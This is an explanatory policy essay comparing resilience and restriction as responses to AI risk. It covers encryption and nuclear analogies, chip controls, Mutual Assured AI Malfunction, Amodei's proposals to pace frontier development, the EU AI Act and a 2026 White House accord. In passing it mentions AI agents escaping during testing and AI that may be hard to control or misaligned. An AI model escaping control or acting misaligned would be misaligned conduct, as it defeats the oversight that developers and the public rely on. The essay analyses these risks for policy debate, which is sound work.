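Kapoor and Narayanan use the history of encryption to warn against restricting AI. American officials once feared that software for scrambling messages would help criminals hide from the police. They limited its export, proposed a way for the government to read private messages, and criminally investigated a programmer who had released encryption software. Court rulings and later government decisions reversed these restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

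The comparison with encryption is weaker for AI that can attack. Encryption may hide a criminal's messages, but this kind of AI could find a way into a hospital's computers. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that Americans have sometimes accepted more government power in response to a new technology, as when terrorists' use of dynamite led to more FBI surveillance.

Kapoor and Narayanan also compare AI with nuclear weapons. Governments limited the spread of these weapons with a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and occasionally military force. This worked to some extent because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI has no such physical bottleneck, since the main methods are well known and rival states can match the best models within months. Governments that tried to stop AI from spreading would therefore need ever stronger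 powers. They might start by restricting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and end up deciding which research people can publish.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and argues that comparing it to electricity misses the danger to national security. It likens AI chips to uranium and recommends that governments track chips, stop smugglers and prevent theft of the most advanced models. It also recommends that AI companies detect and refuse malicious users, much as DNA suppliers refuse orders for known pathogens.

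How well governments can limit AI by controlling chips, as they limit nuclear weapons by controlling uranium, depends on what they want to prevent. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed to train a dangerous model, which weakens chip controls just as it weakens a fixed cap on computing. Someone who downloaded a finished model would need far fewer chips to run it. But running thousands of copies at once would still take a lot of chips, so chip controls could limit the size of an attack even when they could no longer prevent one.

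Hendrycks and colleagues have a separate proposal for rival great powers, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project with cyberattacks or, in the extreme case, strikes on its data centres. The researchers believe the leading AI powers are already in this position, and that it could be as stable as nuclear deterrence.

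It is also the most extreme form of restriction, because no legislature or court would have a say. It relies on states correctly judging what their rivals are doing, and a state that mistook an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend giving clear warnings before each escalation, being more open about data centres, and building them far from cities. These steps would make a mistake less likely and less deadly, but rivals would have to cooperate on them.

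### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

For years, software has been better than people at finding security flaws. A fuzzer, for instance, feeds a program huge numbers of strange inputs until one makes it fail. Criminals can download fuzzers as easily as anyone else, but Kapoor and Narayanan argue that defenders have benefited more, partly because they have better access to the systems they are testing. AI could also help defenders more than attackers, though this wouldn't hold for every defender.

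Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Defenders repair some of them, then attackers search for the rest.

| | Share of flaws defenders repair | Chance that attackers find each remaining flaw | Flaws attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20% | 10% | 8 |
| With AI, at a company that uses it well | 90% | 50% | 5 |
| With AI, at a hospital that repairs no more than before | 20% | 50% | 40 |

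The same AI makes the company a little safer and leaves the hospital with five times as many flaws that attackers can use. Kapoor and Narayanan expect this kind of unevenness, and say schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They also admit that earlier changes of this type were painful. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. They therefore want AI-assisted security testing for organisations that can't now defend themselves, and rewards for experts who report flaws beyond those in tech companies' products.

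It also matters who gets the AI first. If attackers had it while the company was still repairing only 20 per cent of its flaws, they could exploit 40 flaws there as well. Holding a model back for a few months while defenders use it is a mild restriction that makes resilience more effective. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this, and they regard pre-release testing as a fairly modest intervention.

Attacks are harder in biology than in computer security, but defence is slower. Someone who wants to release a virus needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. If AI made an attacker four times as likely to get a workable design, new screening that blocked three quarters of the orders for it would cancel out the increase. But nobody can vaccinate a population as quickly as a software company can send a fix to millions of computers, which can take just a day. Because failing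 to prevent an attack would do so much more harm, the case for withholding dangerous abilities is stronger in biology.

Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the models available to the public are at most a few months behind the best ones. If they are right, withholding the best models can't be a permanent defence. But the short gap is also a problem for resilience. If the gap were six months and a hospital needed three years to replace its old computers, the hospital would have only a sixth of the time it needed.

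Kapoor and Narayanan call governments' policy on resilience "underwhelming". They explain that such policy requires legislators, agencies and many local organisations to work together, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still described resilience as the most neglected defence against AI risks.

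This admission weakens their case, because they assume a competent government when they assess resilience and a clumsy or power-hungry one when they assess restriction. A fair comparison has to assume the same quality of government for both. Under a bad government, officials may abuse the powers that restriction gives them, but resilience would leave the hospital undefended.

National self-interest might persuade governments to do more. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) argues that AI accidents may be inevitable because people are adding unpredictable agents to systems that are already too complex to understand fully. Countries would then compete on what they gain from AI minus what they lose to accidents. Suppose one country gains 100 a year from AI and loses 40 to accidents. A second country starts two years later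 and gains the same amount, but loses only 10. Its net gain is 90 a year, compared with 60 for the first country, so its total catches up six years after the first country started and is higher from then on. Jackson thinks resilience matters more as accidents become more severe and spread more easily, although that can't hold for a disaster from which nobody recovers.

### Slowing everyone down

Controls on the spread of AI limit who can get a dangerous ability, while *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September to limit how soon anyone gets it. In 2023, Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense, because researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about how a dangerous one would behave. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because of the attack on Hugging Face. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers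 can study, so he thinks an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

Under his plan, outside evaluators would work inside each leading AI company with nearly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where competition law or other rules hindered them. The United States and its allies would also seek agreements with authoritarian governments.

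The speed at which public models catch up is a weaker objection to this plan than to controls on who gets AI, because if the leading companies slowed down, groups that follow their methods would have less to follow. But the plan fails if an important developer refuses to take part, and the early signs were poor. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* described the proposal as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

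According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research was unlikely to slow and that companies could withhold new abilities from the public instead. Withholding them might reduce misuse, but it wouldn't help with agents that escape during testing at a company.

Amodei also has a commercial interest in the outcome. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and he wants to stop China from getting advanced chips. A slowdown that kept competitors in their current order would benefit a company near the front. He may still be right about the danger, but outsiders have good reason to check what Anthropic does with the extra time.

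*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development altogether is "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supports many of these measures in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but doubts they will have much effect. A company could write a risk report that technically complied with the law but revealed little, and he thinks AI companies are already giving evaluators less access than they promised.

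Amodei and his opponents agree that government is slow, but they disagree about what to do. In his earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-moving tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He concludes that AI should slow down so that society can keep up. Kapoor and Narayanan make much the same complaint about the American government, but conclude that it needs to get better at ordinary policymaking.

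### The cost of being wrong

The choice between resilience and restriction depends heavily on whether people can control AI without first giving it the right aims. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that such control "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but the AI Futures Project expects controls to fail once AI becomes superhuman. Both policies have drawbacks whichever view is correct.

| | If AI is easy to control | If AI is hard to control |
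|---|---|---|
| **Resilience first** | Attacks and accidents do damage while hospitals and schools build up their defences. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this cost. | AI systems get past the defences and may do harm that nobody can reverse. The AI Futures Project and Amodei stress this cost. |
| **Restriction first** | People lose useful products, officials gain lasting power over research, and society is unprepared when the restrictions fail. Kapoor and Narayanan stress this cost. | Benefits such as new medicines arrive later, and the danger remains if a rival carries on. Amodei stresses this cost. |

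The worst outcome is in the top right, so it may seem obvious that a cautious government should restrict AI. But it should also ask how much of the danger a restriction would remove. Restriction is worth its cost if

p × e × L > R,

where p is the chance that AI is hard to control, L is the loss if an uncontrolled system causes a catastrophe, e is the share of that expected loss that the restriction would prevent, and R is what the restriction costs. Suppose p is 10 per cent and L is 50 times R. A restriction that prevented half the loss would be worth two and a half times its cost. One that prevented only a tenth, because rivals ignored it or public models soon caught up, would be worth half its cost.

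People can therefore agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about restricting it. Nobody can measure the probability of a catastrophe, and Narayanan and Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. This is a fair objection to precise figures, but a government that ignores the estimates is still making an assumption about that probability.

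Governments could also look for policies that would do reasonably well whichever assumption is right. The think tank CFG did this for Europe, choosing twenty options that performed well in five scenarios, including an arms race between the United States and China and international cooperation.

### What current rules assume

The European Union's AI Act combines several framings. Much of it regulates particular uses, such as choosing job applicants, which fits the view of AI as a tool whose risks depend on how it is used. But it also gives duties to developers of general-purpose AI models, however their customers use them. Developers of the most powerful models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, so it treats capability as a source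 of danger before the model's uses are known. When classifying a model, regulators can also consider how many businesses use it, which is closer to the concerns of people who see AI as a general purpose technology.

Illinois's audits also focus on developers. They depend on an outside auditor being able to tell whether a company is managing its risks, which is easier when the auditor can see training and internal tests as well as the finished product.

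The White House accord of 29 September 2026 describes AI partly as an agent but leaves companies to control it. Trump and six companies signed it voluntarily, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the controls cover alignment during training and that companies are supposed to make sure their models don't hack other systems. Someone who saw AI only as a passive tool would have little reason to ask for that.

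Yet the accord creates no common auditor or testing method, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The accord has none of the features of an extraordinary intervention. It is also a weak resilience policy, because it does nothing about the old computers in hospitals.

On the same day, Trump ordered officials to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allowed. The new name suggests a technology far more powerful than electricity, but it came with very light regulation. A government can therefore use a framing's vocabulary without adopting the policies that usually go with it. A new federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

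### Measures both camps accept

At a workshop in July 2025, people from both camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. That November, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint statement with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will remain a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and more cheaply. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal if it arrived within the next decade. Despite disagreeing about whether it will, they support many of the same measures:

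- Researchers should keep working on alignment, but people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and build controls that work even if it is.
- AI systems should not have autonomous control of nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions.
- Leading developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should examine their systems during and after training.
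- The law should protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test AI for safety.
- Governments should hire enough experts to follow what the industry is doing, and watch for any company that is rapidly improving AI in secret.

Both camps also think AI's spread through the economy is generally good, because defenders learn how to use it and people discover its weaknesses. They can support these measures for different reasons. For example, if a company had to report that its new model was unusually good at breaking into computers, a hospital could prepare for attacks, and people who fear an intelligence explosion would get an early warning.

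The measures will be harder to implement than to agree on. For instance, somebody would have to decide how much of Anthropic's research Claude can lead before an AI system effectively controls a technology company.

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that the federal government had taken no concrete action even on the measures both camps supported. The companies that signed the September accord have since promised outside audits, but the law doesn't require them to keep that promise. The accord's four layers of oversight also leave out protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers.
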